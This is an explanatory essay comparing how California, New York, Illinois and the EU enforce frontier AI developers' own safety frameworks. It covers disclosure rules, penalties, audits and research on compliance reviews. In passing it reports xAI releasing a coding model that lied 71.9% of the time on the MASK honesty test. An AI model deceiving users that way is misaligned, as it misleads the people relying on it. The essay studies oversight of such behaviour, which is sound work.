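Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

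The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. California therefore enforces the commitments a developer makes but doesn't require it to commit to much.

A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the public can learn of a change after it has taken effect. The law also leaves open whether a new reading of an old text counts as a modification. If it does not, a developer can avoid the notice rule by calling a change a clarification. OpenAI's February note about misalignment safeguards would have been a good test of this question, because OpenAI published the note but not a modified framework.

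No California agency has the job of interpreting these frameworks. If people disagree about what one means, the state's Attorney General can sue, and a judge then has to decide. Nobody else can sue for the law's penalties, so the Midas Project could only complain in public. The law does not require judges to defer to the developer's reading.

A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

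The exception does not cover the duty to comply. If a developer sincerely misreads its framework, leaves out a required safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement may be excused, but the missing safeguard is still a violation. Good faith could affect only the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

The maximum fine is now $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, compares this with Anthropic's revenue, then almost $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could still hurt it much more by damaging its reputation than through the fine.

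SB 53 also gives some employees a way to take a disputed reading outside the company. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the employer may not retaliate. A safety reviewer overruled by leadership on what the framework means could use this protection if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The Attorney General may know little about a framework's technical terms, so a report from someone who helped apply them could be more useful than a complaint from a campaign group.

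Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of the law's definitions of one require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so some serious failures need not be reported. The July breach at Hugging Face triggered no duty under the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, and in August asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

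### Whether OpenAI's framework is legally binding

Press reports have differed on whether OpenAI's safety commitments are legally binding. In February 2026, Nolan reported that they were "now legally binding under California law". In July, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement.

Both could be right under the statute, because a developer must obey "its own frontier AI framework" and the answer depends on which document that is. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but published it on 28 May, almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January.

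The Preparedness Framework fits the legal definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Unless OpenAI had published another document for the purpose, it was probably the binding framework in February. By July OpenAI had named a replacement, and the Preparedness Framework was better described as voluntary.

The change matters because the two documents contain different promises. The highest cyber tier in the OpenAI document on legal compliance uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but reaching it does not require OpenAI to halt development. The document also does not list misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, which were the item in dispute in February. It does contain a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Under the document,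 OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts but does not have to.

California could still use the Preparedness Framework in two ways. First, the legal definition depends on what a document does, and no clause of SB 53 says the developer's label decides the matter. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. The Attorney General could argue that at least those details are part of the binding framework. Second, the ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, it could break the law even if following it was voluntary.

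No court is known to have ruled on either argument. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could give a judge the first chance to interpret some of the company's safety promises.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize. Before the law took effect, however, Anthropic named a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one it would use to comply with SB 53, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". SB 53 therefore did not clearly require Anthropic to explain its 2026 amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company published a changelog anyway.

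Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If the city ordered the archive's trustees to publish a reading-room policy and obey it, they could similarly post a page promising to protect manuscripts "as appropriate" and keep the camera rule in a separate handbook. The city could then enforce the page but not the camera rule.

A more charitable explanation for having two documents is that a company may want to set itself goals that go beyond the law and revise them as it learns, without risking a fine each time. But most public discussion of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns the detailed policies, which readers can easily mistake for the ones the state enforces.

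### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It copies most of California's wording, including the duty to comply, the 30-day rule and the good-faith exception for statements. One small difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which gives the state a better argument that a vague framework breaks the law even if the developer follows it.

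The RAISE Act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can make rules, and large developers must pay for it and file a disclosure statement with it every two years. It could decide what "in detail" means before a dispute arises, depending on how far its rule-making power extends. But only the New York Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework, and private citizens cannot sue. California has no such office.

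New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They would have been ten times as high under the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also found that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This helps explain why these laws enforce the developers' own documents.

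Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which requires a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. The penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. As in the other two states, developers have 30 days to publish material changes to their frameworks, along with a justification.

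According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the law's framework provisions also start in 2028, although most of the law takes effect a year earlier.

Once the audits start, a developer must hire a third party to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor cannot report on compliance without deciding what the framework requires. For example, two auditors could disagree about OpenAI's table of cyber safeguards, as OpenAI and its critics did, and reach opposite findings.

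Illinois will therefore have outside auditors interpret these documents regularly, without waiting for a lawsuit. An auditor's opinion would not be final, since the Attorney General could still disagree and leave a judge to decide. The developer also hires the auditor, and an auditor who finds fault too readily may not be hired again. Commercial ethics boards face a similar pressure to be lenient.

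The audits may also be difficult to do well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, warned that third-party audits and other central requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors can check whether a developer held a required meeting or published a required report, but they will find it harder to check whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

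Federal rules could also replace Illinois's audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law requires the state to designate federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, including requirements for independent audits, and a developer could then comply with those instead.

### Europe regulates the risk as well as the promise

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own policies say. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. Developers that do not sign must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

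The duty to have a policy like the Preparedness Framework comes from the code, which companies sign voluntarily. Nolan wrote in a July article that the Act makes such a policy mandatory, and that is close to the practical effect.

Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its European framework.

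The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to reduce its risks. It can therefore reject a developer's reading of its own framework, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. It can also act without deciding what the framework means, because a developer that followed its framework perfectly might still fail to reduce a systemic risk. In February, for example, a European regulator could have asked whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to use inside OpenAI without first deciding what the columns in OpenAI's table meant.

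Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the Commission has to prove that the developer breached the Act, and breaking a promise in a framework would only be evidence of a breach.

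### Evaluators, auditors and other voluntary checks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report gives some idea of what such evaluators can do. METR applied Anthropic's own threshold to Anthropic's private evidence, much as a court or an auditor would with a disputed framework. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and remained free to disagree. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, though the order of events does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

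On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

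Signing the accord does not show that a company has hired an auditor or given a committee any new power. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, so the accord's provision on committees may change little there. The auditor could matter more if it checks the company against its detailed safety policy. An audit against the less detailed legal document would add little to what Illinois will require.

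OpenAI has also made promises to California's Attorney General, who agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring after it promised, among other things, to prioritize safety, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover decisions like those OpenAI's staff made around the July breach, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and when to resume testing it. A promise to prioritize safety is even vaguer than the framework, but the Attorney General can judge whether OpenAI has kept it.

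| Check | Does it bind the developer to its text? | Must the developer publish changes with reasons? | Who decides a disputed reading? | What can follow from a wrong one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
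| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | The auditor at first, then a judge if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly, through the code | It must give them to the AI Office | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if it breaks the Act |
| Embedded evaluators and the White House accord | No | Only if it chooses to | The developer | Criticism |

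### Research on checking compliance

Researchers proposed more systematic reviews before any of these laws required them. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, discuss who could review a developer, what evidence the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance and how much to publish. For each question, they offer options ranging from minimal to comprehensive. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation and could expose its secrets.

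The timing of a review is especially important when an interpretation is disputed. A reviewer who sees the interpretation before it takes effect could block it, as the International Accounting Standards Board can block an agenda decision, but only if the developer has agreed to wait. After a release, a reviewer can only report that the developer used a bad interpretation.

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a check inside the company. Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board of directors and are independent of senior management. At OpenAI, an internal auditor could receive complaints from staff and tell the board that leadership had adopted a doubtful reading of the safety policy, but the board would still have to be willing to act.

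Both proposals assume that the policy requires something a reviewer can check. Coggins and colleagues (2025) tested this for OpenAI in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*. They sorted the framework's provisions into categories such as demanding, requesting, encouraging, allowing and refusing an action, and compared the risks it covers with a large MIT catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

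"Guarantee" is a demanding standard, since a company cannot guarantee much with a policy it can amend. The framework also covers only a small part of a general catalogue of dangers because it was designed to focus on a few severe ones. The finding about the chief executive is more serious because it concerns the dangers the framework does address. If leadership may accept any remaining risk, a reviewer can find that OpenAI followed its procedure perfectly and still learn little about whether the model was safe.

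The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Whether strict readings make promises vaguer

A developer that expects a judge or an auditor to enforce its safety policy has a reason to promise less. A threshold of 50% on a named test is much easier to enforce than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. If outsiders insist on one fixed reading of each commitment, companies may stop making specific ones, and the public would then know less about what they intend to do.

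Gallagher's account of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a specific safety policy can create problems for the developer that wrote it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for programming. Anyone could compare the two numbers, so xAI had to defend an exception that it would not have needed under a vaguer policy.

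Anthropic and OpenAI have separate compliance documents and kept their most detailed promises in policies they call voluntary, which is some evidence for the objection. But the law did not make them delete those promises. Outsiders can still read the voluntary policies, though they can enforce only the compliance documents, so the loss so far is more in legal force than in information.

Strict rules can also distort judgments about the facts. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But a company that cannot soften the meaning of a threshold has more reason to conclude that its model has not reached that threshold. Outsiders usually find that conclusion harder to check than an interpretation of the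 policy's text.

It would be better for someone other than the developer to set the policy's minimum content, so that the developer cannot escape enforcement by writing less. Looser reading would not solve this problem, because a developer that can choose both the reading and the facts is under no real constraint. As models for outside standard-setting, Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Under it, the government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them.

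The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's choice not to prescribe the content of safety policies may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each developer decide how much of its own policy the state can enforce. A legislature could let companies set the thresholds and still require them to state which safeguards each threshold triggers and to publish any new interpretation of those terms before relying on it.
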